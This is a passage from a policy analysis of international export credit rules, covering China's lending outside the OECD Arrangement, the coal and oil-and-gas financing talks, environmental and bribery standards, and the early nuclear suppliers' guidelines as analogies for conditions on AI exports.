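Levit also describes how joint financing can bring outsiders under the Arrangement's terms. Suppose half of a turbine's parts come from the United States and half from Mexico. EXIM supports only American content, so alone it would cover half the sale. Under a joint agreement, it can cover the whole sale while Bancomext, the Mexican agency, reinsures the Mexican half. Because EXIM has to follow the Arrangement, Bancomext ends up backing a loan on the same terms, even though Mexico is outside it. EXIM's *Report to the U.S. Congress on Global Export Credit Competition*, which covers 2025, lists 20 agencies with which it has such agreements, including those of two outsiders, Israel and the United Arab Emirates.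 EXIM always leads when it works with the Emirati agency. The effect is small so far. In 2025, EXIM used these agreements to support about $688 million of American exports, and 51 of the 53 deals were in aviation.

Some outsiders wanted to become participants. A country does not have to belong to the OECD to join, because the existing participants can invite any government that is willing to apply the rules. An outsider can therefore improve its chances by complying. Korea joined in 1997, when it was already a developed country. Türkiye had applied to be an observer by 2001 and was still only an observer when Hopewell wrote in 2019, but EXIM now lists it as a participant. Brazil, which had a decade-long dispute with Canada over aircraft, joined only the understanding on aircraft and showed no interest in the rest of the agreement.

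Apart from Korea, and Brazil in aircraft, these countries lent too little to worry the participants. Türkiye provided 0.16 per cent of the OECD's export credit by Hopewell's figures, and Mexico's share rounded to zero. The agreement thus spread most easily to countries whose loans were least likely to take sales from participants.

### How much China lends, and on what terms

The agreement's participants in 1978 included every major provider of export credit. That had changed by 2014, when Brazil, Russia, India and China together provided 40 per cent of the world's official export finance, up from less than 3 per cent in 2000. Most of the increase came from China. It provided $58 billion of export credit in 2014, more than all the G7 countries combined, while the United States provided $12 billion. China also spent $43 billion financing overseas investment that promoted its exports.

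EXIM estimates that China provided about $23.5 billion in export credit in 2025 and the United States $5.1 billion. Italy provided the most, $26.4 billion. By EXIM's estimates, China lent between four and five times as much as the United States in both 2014 and 2025. China's lending has fallen, but by less than a comparison of those two years' figures suggests, because EXIM calculated them differently. Its latest report puts China's peak at about $39 billion, in 2018, well below the $58 billion it once estimated for 2014. The current estimate covers China Eximbank and the insurer Sinosure, leaves out aid loans generous enough to meet the Arrangement's minimum, and subtracts loans that both agencies may have supported. Neither agency answered EXIM's request for data, so EXIM's staff estimated the total from news reports, commercial databases and academic research.

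The terms of Chinese loans rarely become public. Hopewell collected several cases where they did and compared the terms with the limits the export credit agreement would have placed on a participant.

| Deal | Chinese terms | The Arrangement's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotives for Pakistan, $500 million | 8% premium | Premium of at least about 21% |
| Rail equipment for Argentina, $10 billion credit line | 19 years to repay | 14 years at most |
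| Convention centre in Jamaica, $45 million | 2% interest, 20 years to repay | About 5% interest, a 20% premium and 10 years at most |
| Bridge in Serbia, €170 million | 3% interest, 15 years to repay | At least 5% interest, a premium of 12–25% and 10 years at most |
| Coal power plant in Serbia, $1.25 billion | 3% interest, 15 years to repay | About 4% interest, a premium of 12–25% and 12 years at most |

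The gap in premiums was large enough to decide a sale. If the loan to Pakistan covered 85 per cent of the locomotives' price, the lower premium saved the buyer about $55 million, or 11 per cent of that price.

Telecommunications is the closest of these markets to AI. China Development Bank gave Huawei a $30 billion credit line, which Huawei used to offer loans to foreign phone companies. Tele Norte, a Brazilian company, said publicly that it had chosen Huawei over European and American suppliers because of this financing. The interest rate on its loan was about 4 per cent, when market rates were about 6 per cent, and payments did not start for two years. América Móvil, the largest mobile operator in Latin America, gave cheap Chinese finance as its main reason for a $1 billion order. These statements are unusually good evidence that financing decided the sales, because they come from the buyers.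 Hopewell also reports a claim that the credit line helped Huawei's sales in India grow from $50 million to $2.5 billion in a year, but this is less convincing because Huawei's equipment was also cheap.

Loans whose terms leak may not be typical. Hopewell notes that China's standard interest rates are believed to be close to market rates or the Arrangement's, and that its lenders save their best offers for sales that will get a Chinese company into a new market. An official from a rival agency told her that China did not have to go far below the market on any single term, because several small concessions added up to an attractive package.

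Fred Hochberg, then chairman of the US agency EXIM, said in 2011 that it had matched the Chinese financing in Pakistan to support a bid by General Electric. EXIM could do this only because it had found out what China was offering. China does not notify the agreement's participants of its loans, and an official at another agency told Hopewell that if China undercuts the rules, "we won't even know it's happening".

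Congress has since made it easier for EXIM to compete with Chinese offers that it cannot see. In 2019 it created the China and Transformational Exports Program and told EXIM to reserve at least a fifth of its lending authority, or $27 billion, for it. The programme can offer longer repayment terms than EXIM's ordinary loans and accepts less American content. For ten technologies, including AI and semiconductors, applicants do not have to show that they face a Chinese rival, so an American AI exporter can get help even if there is no Chinese offer. Applicants exporting anything else must show that they face one, and the Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank of the United States* (2026) warns that this can be difficult because Chinese finance is so opaque. EXIM says that it still follows the Arrangement.

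The participants could in theory take China to the WTO, but trade lawyers told Hopewell that this would be extraordinarily difficult. China's terms vary from loan to loan, so it would be hard to show that a whole programme is illegal. A complaint about a single loan would depend on evidence the lender keeps secret, and would probably be as slow as the aircraft and shipbuilding disputes.

### The talks of 2012 to 2020

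The United States first pressed China to join the Arrangement, and China refused. In February 2012, after President Obama met Xi Jinping, China's incoming leader, the two governments announced plans for a group to write new guidelines for all the major lenders. This group, the International Working Group on Export Credits, had eighteen members. Nine were participants in the Arrangement: the United States, the European Union, Canada, Japan, Korea, Norway, Switzerland, Australia and New Zealand. The other nine were Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Indonesia, Israel, Malaysia and Turkey. China had insisted on inviting the other eight non-participants so that the Arrangement's participants would not be in the majority.

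The participants wanted general rules that would replace the Arrangement and bind everyone. For three years China would discuss only government financing for exports of ships and medical equipment. The United States and several other members gave no export credit for ships, and governments gave very little for medical equipment. China also kept interest rates, premiums and transparency off the agenda. In 2015 it agreed to discuss general rules, but a year later negotiators said the talks still had no real content.

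By then some participants had lowered their hopes. A senior American official told Hopewell in 2015 that the best likely result was better transparency, and that even this would be quite an accomplishment. The OECD countries described their lending programmes to the group, which was a small concession because they already shared this information with one another. China provided nothing comparable.

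The European Union, the United States, Japan and others abandoned the talks in 2020. Atkins's *Coming to an Arrangement* reports that they blamed "significantly divergent" positions on core issues. The Congressional Research Service names transparency as one of them.

The participants and China had opposite interests in transparency. Without notification, the participants would have had to take China's word that it was keeping to any limits it accepted. But notifying its terms would have shown China's competitors exactly what to match, and China would have gained only restraint from lenders it was already outspending. Its banks probably also wanted to hide their best terms from other borrowers, who might have asked for the same.

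Most of the officials Hopewell quotes on the talks appear to be Western, and they describe China as stalling. China's wish to start with single sectors was less strange than they suggest, because Western governments had also begun with single products, such as ships. But those governments had been willing to discuss loan terms. With interest rates and premiums excluded, the working group had little left to agree on, even for ships.

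### China's reasons for staying out

Chen Deming, a former Chinese commerce minister, wrote that the Arrangement "aims to solve the problem of international competition among developed countries". He argued that it does not fully reflect the concerns of developing countries, and that China, as one of them, should not be expected to join. Chinese officials have also said they will not accept rules China had no part in making. The working group was meant to answer this second objection by letting China help write its rules from the start. China still held back, which suggests that it objected to the limits themselves.

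China had economic reasons to object. Its government believed the country could not grow much richer by making cheap consumer goods and had to move into more advanced industries, including rail equipment, aircraft and information technology. Export credit helps companies that grew in the Chinese market win their first customers abroad. When growth slowed in the 2010s, China also needed foreign buyers for what its factories could not sell at home. One negotiator said the Chinese attitude was to ask why China should agree not to use its own money.

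The United States and other rich countries had also protected and subsidised young industries while they were developing, and Korea used export credit to build up its exporters before it joined the Arrangement. From China's point of view, the participants were proposing to ban a method that had helped countries like Korea catch up. This argument is weaker for China, as the world's largest lender, than for a small newcomer, and it does not explain why China would not even describe its programmes. Still, Korea accepted the limits once its industries could compete without subsidised loans, and China may do the same if it reaches that point.

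Chen's claim to speak for developing countries also has some merit, because many of them are buyers. Jamaica borrowed at 2 per cent for its convention centre, and would have paid far more under the Arrangement's limits. A rule against undercutting takes cheap loans away from poorer countries, few of which have a say in the rule.

### How the participants loosened their own rules

China's absence made the participants reluctant to tighten their rules. In 2016, negotiators told Hopewell that participants no longer wanted to discuss many issues because they saw no reason to accept limits that would not apply to China, the biggest lender.

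In March 2023 the participants agreed to loosen the rules instead. They raised the maximum repayment period for most projects to 15 years, from 8.5 or 10. Climate-friendly projects could have up to 22 years, up from limits of 10 to 18. They also allowed more flexible repayment schedules and adjusted the minimum premiums for longer loans. David Drysdale, the head of the OECD's export credits division, told Atkins that the ten-year limit dated from a time when OECD countries were the major lenders, but "now you have other competitors".

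According to Hopewell, Chinese loans usually ran for 12 to 15 years, and some ran for more than 20. The new general limit therefore let participants offer loans as long as China's usual ones. Under the old rules, Supplier A's government could have offered the 12-year data centre loan in the earlier example only if it was matching a rival or had agreed an exception with the other participants.

Competition was only one reason for the change. Exporters complained that their equipment lasted much longer than the loans that paid for it, and that commercial lenders already offered longer terms. Governments also wanted to promote clean energy. The participants rejected a request from Business at OECD, a lobby group, to cut the minimum down payment permanently from 15 to 5 per cent, as they had done temporarily during the pandemic. They also rejected 18-year loans for every project, which many in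 the industry wanted, and they kept the minimum interest rate. A borrower with a longer loan pays less each year but still pays unsubsidised interest, so the reform did not bring back the subsidies that the Arrangement was created to stop.

Some participants are also lending more flexibly. EXIM describes a growing number of "semi-tied" loans, in which an agency expects the borrower to buy its country's exports but does not strictly require it. Some of these loans follow the Arrangement's terms, while others use market terms. Under one programme, for instance, Italy stopped covering borrowers that did not go on to buy Italian goods. This resembles the informally tied aid that the participants had argued about earlier.

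A second reform is under discussion. The heads of the G7 countries' export credit agencies met in Washington in April 2026 and agreed to work together on "OECD Arrangement Modernisation II". Their communiqué, *Heads of G7 Export Credit Agencies* (2026), calls for more flexible financing and mentions possible cooperation on AI. It also says that there may be a need to address tied aid and "the intent of any further transparency". This vague wording may mean only that the agencies want to know what more disclosure would be for. But some of these governments now seem unsure about disclosing more of their own lending, even though they all left the talks with China partly because it would not disclose its lending.

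Some members of Congress would rather get China to follow the Arrangement's rules than change them. A draft bill discussed in a House committee in March 2026 would require the Treasury Secretary to report on a strategy, in cooperation with allies, to make China comply. American negotiators have already tried to do this twice and failed.

### Has the agreement eroded since 2019?

Hopewell concluded in 2019 that China's lending was eroding the Arrangement and might bring back competition through subsidies. EXIM's later figures allow a rough test of this. The table shows official export credit with a term of at least two years, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

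| Year | Under the Arrangement ($ billion) | Outside it ($ billion) | Share under the Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 66.9 | 49.0 | 58% |
| 2019 | 74.3 | 41.8 | 64% |
| 2022 | 67.4 | 11.4 | 86% |
| 2025 | 98.5 | 24.1 | 80% |

The last column rose by 22 percentage points in nine years, when it should have fallen if more lending were escaping the rules. No participant has left, and Türkiye has joined. In 2025 nobody reported to EXIM a specific loan that broke the rules, although this is weak evidence about China, whose loans are secret.

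The table gives less reason for confidence in the rules themselves, because the 2025 loans count as complying with limits that the participants had loosened in 2023, partly in response to outside competition. Much of the increase in 2025 came from a few very large deals, including Italian loans for cruise ships and a French nuclear project, so the total may soon fall again.

China cut back its overseas lending because it had lost money on its loans, not because of the Arrangement. It had made no promises to the participants. Chinese regulators tightened the risk rules for state lenders in 2017, after overseas projects had failed and borrowers had defaulted. Lending dropped after 2018 and fell further during the pandemic.

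Some Chinese finance may have shifted from export credit agencies to other sources. EXIM's researchers collected a limited set of deals by state-owned companies in the programme's ten technologies. They found that the number of cross-border deals more than doubled between 2018 and 2019, then stayed at about 50 a year. The companies increasingly used their own money or borrowed from state-owned commercial banks, whose loans do not appear in the table. The researchers counted deals rather than dollars and included Huawei, which is private, so their data cannot show how much lending shifted. But an agreement that covers only export credit agencies would not cover this money even if China signed it.

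Hopewell was right that China's absence would weaken the limits, and the longer repayment periods are the clearest sign of this. The subsidy war she feared has not happened. The participants have faced less pressure than she expected because China, their largest competitor, cut back its lending for its own reasons. If China started lending again as it did in 2018, they would come under pressure to loosen the interest rate and premium rules as well.

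## Has the export credit system ever protected standards rather than prices?

After setting the Arrangement's pricing rules, exporting governments added rules on harm, covering coal plants, environmental and human-rights damage, and bribery. These are a closer comparison for conditions that protect other people, because the pricing rules save the participants' own money. Some of these later rules changed what governments supported. But the strictest one, on coal, came only after buyers had begun to lose interest and China, the largest outside lender, had promised to stop building coal plants abroad.

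### The 2015 limits on coal plants

In 2013 the Obama administration ended most American public finance for coal plants abroad. Britain, France, the Netherlands and several Nordic countries adopted similar policies, and the United States asked the other participants in the Arrangement to do the same. OECD countries had provided almost half of the $73 billion in coal export credits worldwide over seven years, according to campaigners' figures that Darby cites in *Hidden subsidy for dirty power plants will be eliminated*.

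Japan, the biggest exporter of the less efficient plants, resisted, arguing that developing countries needed affordable power and that its efficient plants were the best way to provide it, as Moritsugu (2015) reported in *OECD countries to limit overseas financing for coal plants*. Scientific American's *U.S. Strikes Deal to Block Coal Plants Worldwide* describes another common objection, that China would fill any gap the participants left. This objection weakened in September 2015, when China agreed with the United States to "work towards strictly controlling public investment" in high-carbon projects. The United States and Japan reached a compromise the next month.

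South Korea and Australia held out until November and won further exemptions. Australia did not finance coal plants through export credits, as The Conversation's *How the OECD agreement deals another blow to coal worldwide* points out, although it does export coal. Australia could still bargain over a limit on other countries' loans because the participants decide by consensus.

The rules took effect in January 2017 and set limits according to each generating unit's size and efficiency. Efficiency depends largely on the temperature and pressure of the unit's steam. The table is based on the OECD's *Sector Understanding on Export Credits for Coal-Fired Electricity Generation Projects* (2015). "Poorest countries" means those that can borrow from the World Bank's fund for poor countries.

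| Type of unit | Over 500 megawatts | 300 to 500 megawatts | Under 300 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-supercritical, or under 750 g of CO2 per kilowatt-hour | 12-year loan | 12-year loan | 12-year loan |
| Supercritical, or 750–850 g | No support | 10-year loan, poorest countries | 10-year loan, poorest countries |
| Subcritical, or over 850 g | No support | No support | 10-year loan, poorest countries |

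A government also had to notify the others at least ten days before committing itself, and show that cleaner alternatives were not viable.

The exemption that Australia and South Korea obtained allowed supercritical units of up to 500 megawatts in any country where no more than 90 per cent of people had electricity. That included almost all of Africa and most of Asia. American officials called the change a "tweak" because such plants were extremely rare in middle-income countries. Another exemption covered isolated places such as islands. A transitional clause covered projects that had invited bids before 2017, provided that they had completed their feasibility study and environmental assessment and that the agency acted on the application "expeditiously".

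Even with these exemptions, the limits would have excluded more than two-thirds of the coal projects that agencies supported between 2003 and 2013, according to an OECD estimate that Rowland reports in *OECD restricts export credits for coal-fired power plants*. But the most efficient plants could still get loans at any size and in any country, and a Greenpeace analyst quoted by Darby said they emitted only about 5 per cent less than the supercritical plants.

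### What Japan and South Korea went on financing

Two years after the deal, most participating governments had stopped financing coal, but Japan and South Korea were still providing billions of dollars for it, according to NRDC's *Too Coal-Hearted*. Some of those that stopped had decided to before 2015. The agreement therefore mattered most for Japan and South Korea, which had resisted it.

*ECA Support for Coal in the Face of OECD Financing Restrictions* (DeAngelis 2018), a report for the campaign group Friends of the Earth, listed fifteen coal plants that participants' agencies were supporting or might support. DeAngelis judged that six met the efficiency limits and seven did not. The developers of the other two had not disclosed the technology. Japanese or Korean agencies had already backed five of the fifteen, three of which met the limits.

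DeAngelis calls this a "flagrant violation", which is a stronger charge than her evidence supports. For Nghi Son 2, a plant in Vietnam that exceeded the size limit for its type, the Japan Bank for International Cooperation relied on the transitional clause. The bank said the environmental assessment dated from 2015, but it did not obtain the document until June 2017. Whether it broke the rules depends on what counts as a "fully completed" assessment and "expeditious" action, which the participants had not defined. For another plant, Tanjung Jati B in Indonesia, the bank used a kind of loan that DeAngelis thought fell outside the Arrangement. The bank later said it would apply the Arrangement to all its support.

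Lending figures show no immediate effect. Finance for coal plants outside China peaked at $38 billion in 2017, the first year of the restrictions, according to Carbon Brief's *Coal project financing outside of China hits 12-year low*. These figures include private and Chinese lenders, so they cannot show what the participants' agencies would have lent without the rules. Some borrowers may also have hurried to use the transitional clause.

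*The Club-based Climate Regime and OECD Negotiations* (Liao, 2021) found that China's growing market share shaped what Japan and South Korea would accept in negotiating the 2015 rules. It concluded that a club of exporters "proved ineffective absent China's participation". Later in 2021, China promised to stop building coal plants abroad, without joining the club.

### China's pledge and the 2021 ban

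South Korea, the third-largest public lender for coal plants abroad, promised in April 2021 to stop. Japan, the second-largest, held out until the final stages of a G7 ministers' meeting in May, still arguing that China would step in with less efficient plants, according to Mother Jones' *Richest Nations Vow to Stop Supporting Overseas Coal Production* (2021). In June the G7 leaders, including Japan's, agreed to end support for "unabated" plants, which do not capture their carbon dioxide.

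China was the largest lender. On 21 September President Xi Jinping told the United Nations that China would not build new coal power projects abroad. *Coal @ COP26*, by the climate think tank E3G, estimated that this could affect 40 gigawatts of planned plants in 20 countries.

A month later the Arrangement's participants agreed to ban export credits and tied aid for new unabated coal plants, despite opposition from Australia. The ban took effect on 1 November 2021. It also covers equipment for existing plants, unless the equipment captures carbon or reduces pollution without extending the plant's life or capacity. It ended the exemptions for ultra-supercritical plants and for poor countries.

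By 2022 finance for coal plants outside China had fallen to a little over half a billion dollars, almost 70 times less than in 2017. A ban that began in November 2021 cannot explain most of this fall. New coal plants already cost more than new renewable ones in 35 countries, including Indonesia, Vietnam and Pakistan, according to WRI's *South Korea and Japan Will End Overseas Coal Financing*, published before China's pledge. Private lenders were also leaving. Standard Chartered had refused to finance Nghi Son 2, and two French banks had stayed out of the Japan-backed plants in Indonesia.

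China seems to have kept the financial part of its promise. Five years on, ABC News' *China has kept its promise to stop funding overseas coal* (2026) reported that China had stopped the funding but that loopholes were helping coal to expand. Xi's promise did not define "new" or "building". Chinese companies kept completing plants they had agreed to earlier, and in Indonesia they built coal plants to power nickel smelters and other factories.

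The G20 Research Group's *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (2022) gave China its lowest score on a separate G20 pledge to end public finance for coal plants abroad. But Argentina and Mexico, which are not significant lenders for foreign coal plants, got the same score, so a low score may reflect a lack of visible action rather than continued lending.

The Arrangement probably had little direct influence on China's decision. Its rules in September 2021 were looser than what China promised, and in both 2015 and 2021 a Chinese statement came shortly before the participants' agreement. The decisions by South Korea and Japan may have mattered more, because they left China as the only large public lender still backing coal abroad. China was also giving up a declining business. Its overseas lending had been falling since 2018, and several buyers were cancelling plants. The talks did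 keep coal on the diplomatic agenda for years, which may have made it harder for Japan and South Korea to continue backing it.

### Why the talks on oil and gas failed

In late 2023 the European Union, Britain and Canada proposed extending the coal ban to oil and gas. Participants' agencies provided an average of $41 billion a year to fossil fuel projects between 2018 and 2020, according to IISD's *An OECD Deal on Ending Oil and Gas Export Credits*. The EU's version covered everything from exploration to power plants. It allowed exceptions in "limited and clearly defined circumstances" consistent with keeping global warming to 1.5°C, and for some plants that capture their carbon. It also required an annual public report on energy loans.

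The talks were confidential, but Climate Home News' *Bid to end export credit help for oil and gas fails* describes each country's position using a South Korean agency's notes that later became public. In March 2024 South Korea, Australia and Türkiye opposed the proposals, and the United States, Japan and Switzerland had reservations. By June most governments accepted the general direction, but South Korea and Türkiye still did not. Türkiye cited energy security. South Korea argued that a ban would be unfair to developing countries outside the OECD. It also had a commercial interest, because its shipyards are leading builders of liquefied gas tankers and its agencies often lend to the buyers.

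The United States also contributed to the failure. It stalled the work for months because of concerns at EXIM, according to Bloomberg News, and began to press for a deal only after Donald Trump won the November 2024 election. The talks broke down on 20 December. DeAngelis told Climate Home that the Americans deserved much of the blame because they had not worked to persuade South Korea as they had over coal.

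The matter is still open, but nobody expects a ban soon. In November 2025 the European Union, Norway, Britain, Australia and Switzerland signed a statement committing them only to voluntary disclosure of their energy loans. Canada, which had co-written one of the original proposals, did not sign. The Council of the European Union's *Report on developments in the EU's export finance system* (2026) says the EU will keep looking for consensus until the international situation is "more favourable".

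Some governments have cut fossil fuel finance without a consensus. The Clean Energy Transition Partnership, a voluntary group, promised in 2021 to end public finance for fossil fuels abroad. Its members provided $3.3 billion of this finance in 2025, about a quarter of their 2019–2021 average, according to Bosshard (2026) in *Export credit agencies are moving away from fossil fuels*. Fox (2026) reports in *New Data Shows US is Worst International Public Financier of Fossil Fuels* that the United States instead increased its fossil fuel finance in 2025, mainly through EXIM.

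A lender may achieve little by withdrawing from a project if other lenders stay. The British and Dutch export credit agencies pulled out of a gas project in Mozambique in 2025, after reports that soldiers guarding the site had killed civilians. EXIM had renewed a $4.7 billion loan to the project that March, and the project went ahead.

### Environmental and human-rights review

The coal ban forbids a product, but most standards apply to how a company carries out a project. The main rules of this kind are the "Common Approaches", an OECD recommendation that governments adopted in 2003 and later extended to social harm and human rights. Like the Arrangement, the recommendation is not legally binding.

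In 1996 EXIM refused on environmental grounds to support American suppliers to China's Three Gorges Dam, which displaced more than a million people. Agencies in Germany, Canada, Switzerland and elsewhere supported their own companies, and American exporters such as Caterpillar complained that they were losing orders. The United States then pressed those countries to adopt common standards, but in 2001 it refused to endorse a first draft because it considered it too weak.

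Suppose a company applies for a ten-year export credit to sell turbines for a large dam. Under the Common Approaches, the agency handles the application in these steps:

1. **Screen.** The agency checks whether the deal needs a review. Large deals do, as do smaller ones in or near sensitive areas and those likely to cause severe human-rights abuses.
2. **Classify.** It puts the project in category A, B or C according to the possible harm. A dam that floods villages would be in category A, for serious and possibly irreversible damage.
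3. **Assess.** For a category A project, the agency requires a full environmental and social impact assessment. It compares the plans with local law and with the standards of the World Bank or its private-sector arm.
4. **Publish.** It makes the assessment public at least 30 days before making a final commitment.
5. **Decide.** It can refuse, agree, or agree on conditions, such as a plan to rehouse the villagers.
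6. **Monitor.** It requires regular reports during construction and can act under the loan contract if the borrower breaks the conditions.
7. **Report.** It tells the other governments, and later the public, which high- and medium-risk projects it has supported.

Agencies competing for the same project can also ask each other which standards they are applying. This makes it harder for a buyer to play them off against each other, though agencies from non-participating countries don't have to answer. The 2003 version let a government support a project that fell short of international standards if it explained why in an annual report to the other governments.

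The weak point is the quality of the assessment, which the developer usually commissions. DeAngelis found serious gaps in several assessments for coal plants. One for Kalselteng 2 in Indonesia left out alternatives to the plant, and one for Nghi Son 2 left out its combined effects with other projects. Nobody had consulted the local community about Vung Ang 2 in Vietnam, which Japan was considering. Environmental staff from the agencies meet to compare practices, but mostly in private, so outsiders have to rely on campaigners' accounts of individual projects. Campaigners tend to choose the worst cases, and successes, such as a company redesigning a project to get a loan, attract little attention.

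Export credit agencies have sometimes enforced their conditions even when that meant withdrawing from a deal. In 2007 the German, Austrian and Swiss agencies agreed to support the Ilısu Dam in Turkey, subject to about 150 conditions covering resettlement, the environment and cultural heritage. In July 2009 they withdrew together because Turkey had not met them. No rival exporter undercut the agencies, but Turkey was able to finance the dam through Turkish banks instead. An Austrian company still supplied the turbines, and the reservoir flooded the ancient town of Hasankeyf.

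### Rules on bribery

The companion recommendation on bribery dates from 2006 and builds on a statement that governments made in 2000. An exporter that wants support must declare that neither it nor anyone acting for it has paid bribes to win the contract. It must also disclose recent convictions and, if asked, the names of its agents and what it pays them. If the agency finds credible evidence of bribery before approving the loan, it must suspend the application. If a court establishes bribery after approval, the agency can refuse to pay out or demand its money back. Another OECD recommendation discourages loans that poor countries cannot afford.

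Governments publish peer reviews of one another's record on foreign bribery, and these reviews also cover export credit agencies. The reviewers have repeatedly urged agencies to train their staff to recognise bribery and report it to the police.

In May 2004 Britain's export credit agency began requiring companies to tell it more about their agents and to give it more power to inspect their records. Rolls-Royce, BAE Systems and Airbus lobbied against the changes, and within months the agency had weakened them. The Corner House, a small campaign group, took the government to court for consulting only the companies. The government agreed to hold a public consultation, and in 2006 it restored most of the stricter rules. That reversal depended on a domestic court case rather than on pressure from other governments. The changes between versions of the rules are public, so this case is better evidence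 of a government loosening a condition for its exporters than anything yet available on AI deals.

The largest penalty came in 2016, when Britain, France and Germany suspended export credits for Airbus aircraft after Airbus told the British agency that some of its past declarations about agents had been inaccurate. Airbus competes with Boeing for almost every large order, but Boeing could not take full advantage of the suspension because EXIM's board had too few members to approve large loans between 2015 and 2019. Airlines could also borrow cheaply from private lenders. The three governments therefore enforced the rule when doing so was unlikely to lose them many sales.

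### Which features made a standard hold

Clear limits on coal lending helped but were not enough. In 2017 anyone could check a coal plant's size and steam pressure, yet Japan and South Korea kept lending because the limits allowed the most efficient plants and the transitional clause was vague. The 2021 ban left much less to interpret. The Common Approaches require judgement at nearly every step, which suits complicated projects but also lets an agency accept a poor assessment.

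The other causes of coal's decline are hard to separate. Between 2017 and 2021, demand fell, private banks withdrew, campaigners put pressure on the Japanese and Korean governments, and China changed its policy. Oil and gas offer a rough comparison. Campaigners pressed for a ban there too, and the EU drafted a broad prohibition. But buyers still wanted gas, South Korea's shipyards had a lot to lose, and no major outsider had weakened the case for continuing by pledging to stop, as China had with coal. Falling demand and China's pledge therefore seem to have mattered more than the wording of the rule.

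Pressure at home can also disappear. In May 2025 EXIM's board voted unanimously to lift its own restrictions on financing coal plants abroad (Bloomberg Law, *US Ex-Im Bank Lifts Curbs on Coal Plant Loans After Trump Order*, 2025). Klasen, Fankhauser and colleagues argue in *Climate-positive export finance* (2026) that climate rules for export credit agencies should be based on legislation because governments can easily revoke policy statements.

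The Arrangement gives some protection of this kind, though it is not law in the United States. Its ban on unabated coal plants remains in the current text, and the United States cannot remove it without the other participants' consent, a requirement that also slowed its adoption. The United States could still leave the Arrangement or ignore the ban, and so far it has had little reason to do either. DeAngelis told Global Trade Review that it was unclear who would want American coal plants (*US Exim opens door to overseas coal-fired power*). But many governments still want police surveillance systems, so a limit on those would be harder to uphold.

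## What do agreements among nuclear, missile and arms suppliers show?

Exporters of nuclear, missile and military technology have negotiated common safety conditions since the early 1970s. Their agreements directly stopped few sales, but they gradually tightened the conditions on which members sell. Powerful members have made exceptions for their partners, and the United States loosened a rule on armed drones partly because China, which is outside the agreement, was selling them. In several of these groups, unlike in the export credit agreement, members promise to consult a government that has refused a sale before they make that sale themselves.

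### Reactor sales and the London meetings

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, sets a safety condition on nuclear exports. Its members may not supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards, which are inspections and records that let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts it to a bomb. But the treaty did not specify which equipment this covered, so a supplier that interpreted the rule narrowly could take orders away from one that interpreted it broadly.

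Fifteen exporting states met in Vienna from 1971 to 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to settle the definition. They wanted to meet the treaty's terms "on a basis of fair commercial competition", according to a history reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*. They agreed on a "trigger list" of goods whose sale requires safeguards, and agreed to report confidentially each year what they had exported to countries outside the treaty.

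In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied without safeguards. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses British archives to show that American officials doubted Zangger's group could respond. The group had tied its work to the NPT, which France, a major exporter, refused to sign.

European companies were meanwhile selling the two technologies that lead most directly to a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with up to eight reactors, an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant. The American company Westinghouse was already building Brazil's first reactor, but West Germany won the order partly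 because the American government would not let Westinghouse offer enrichment or reprocessing. Brazil also doubted that American fuel supplies were reliable, because the United States had stopped accepting new orders for enriched uranium in 1974.

News of the Brazilian deal made the American plan for a suppliers' group more urgent, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*. Seven governments began meeting in London in 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. Kissinger, the American secretary of state, had persuaded France to take part by promising that the group would decide everything by consensus.

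### What the 1978 guidelines required

By January 1978 the group had grown to fifteen governments, which sent their common guidelines to the IAEA. In letters printed in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978), most wrote that they wanted to "remove safeguards and non-proliferation assurances from the field of commercial competition". The export credit agreement took effect three months later and had much the same aim for loans.

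Under the guidelines, a supplier should sell goods on the trigger list only if the buyer's government:

- promises not to use them for any nuclear explosive
- protects them against theft
- accepts IAEA safeguards on them
- obtains the same promises from any country to which it passes them on.

A buyer of an enrichment plant also had to agree not to enrich uranium above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent. If the buyer opened another plant of the same type within 20 years, that plant would need inspections too. The suppliers would presume that it used the technology they had sold, so they would not have to prove copying.

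The guidelines asked suppliers to "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment or reprocessing plants but did not ban the sales. The group's members left the sales that had caused the alarm to bilateral talks, according to the National Security Archive. South Korea gave up its French plant in January 1976 under pressure from the United States, which defended the country and was helping to finance one of its reactors. France told Pakistan in March 1977 that it would cancel its sale to that country. West Germany went ahead with its sale to Brazil, but Brazil finished only one of the eight reactors and never ran the enrichment or reprocessing plant on an industrial scale.

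American pressure therefore ended two of the three plant sales, and it worked best on the buyer that depended most on the United States. Pakistan switched to enrichment as its route to the bomb, which it was already working on with centrifuge designs that the engineer A.Q. Khan had taken from a European company. *Nuclear proliferation. II. Monopoly or cartel* favoured a suppliers' cartel for the sensitive plants but acknowledged the risk that buyers who were refused would develop the technology themselves.

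### The condition that France refused

The suppliers in London argued hardest over full-scope safeguards, which cover every nuclear facility in the buyer's country. The guidelines required safeguards only on the goods supplied and what came from them. A country could therefore import an inspected reactor and still build its own uninspected enrichment plant, as Brazil's military began to do in the late 1970s.

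In 1975 British officials counted four of the seven governments in favour of full-scope safeguards and believed that two more would agree if France did. France refused because the condition would have forced non-members of the NPT to accept the treaty's inspections, and it regarded the treaty as discriminatory. Stewart reports that France would accept only common rules to prevent "distortions between the supplier countries". Britain tried an indirect approach, in which any plant that handled safeguarded material would itself come under safeguards, but the Americans thought France would dislike this almost as much. The Soviet Union and its allies were stricter than France and attached letters in favour of full-scope safeguards when they accepted the guidelines.

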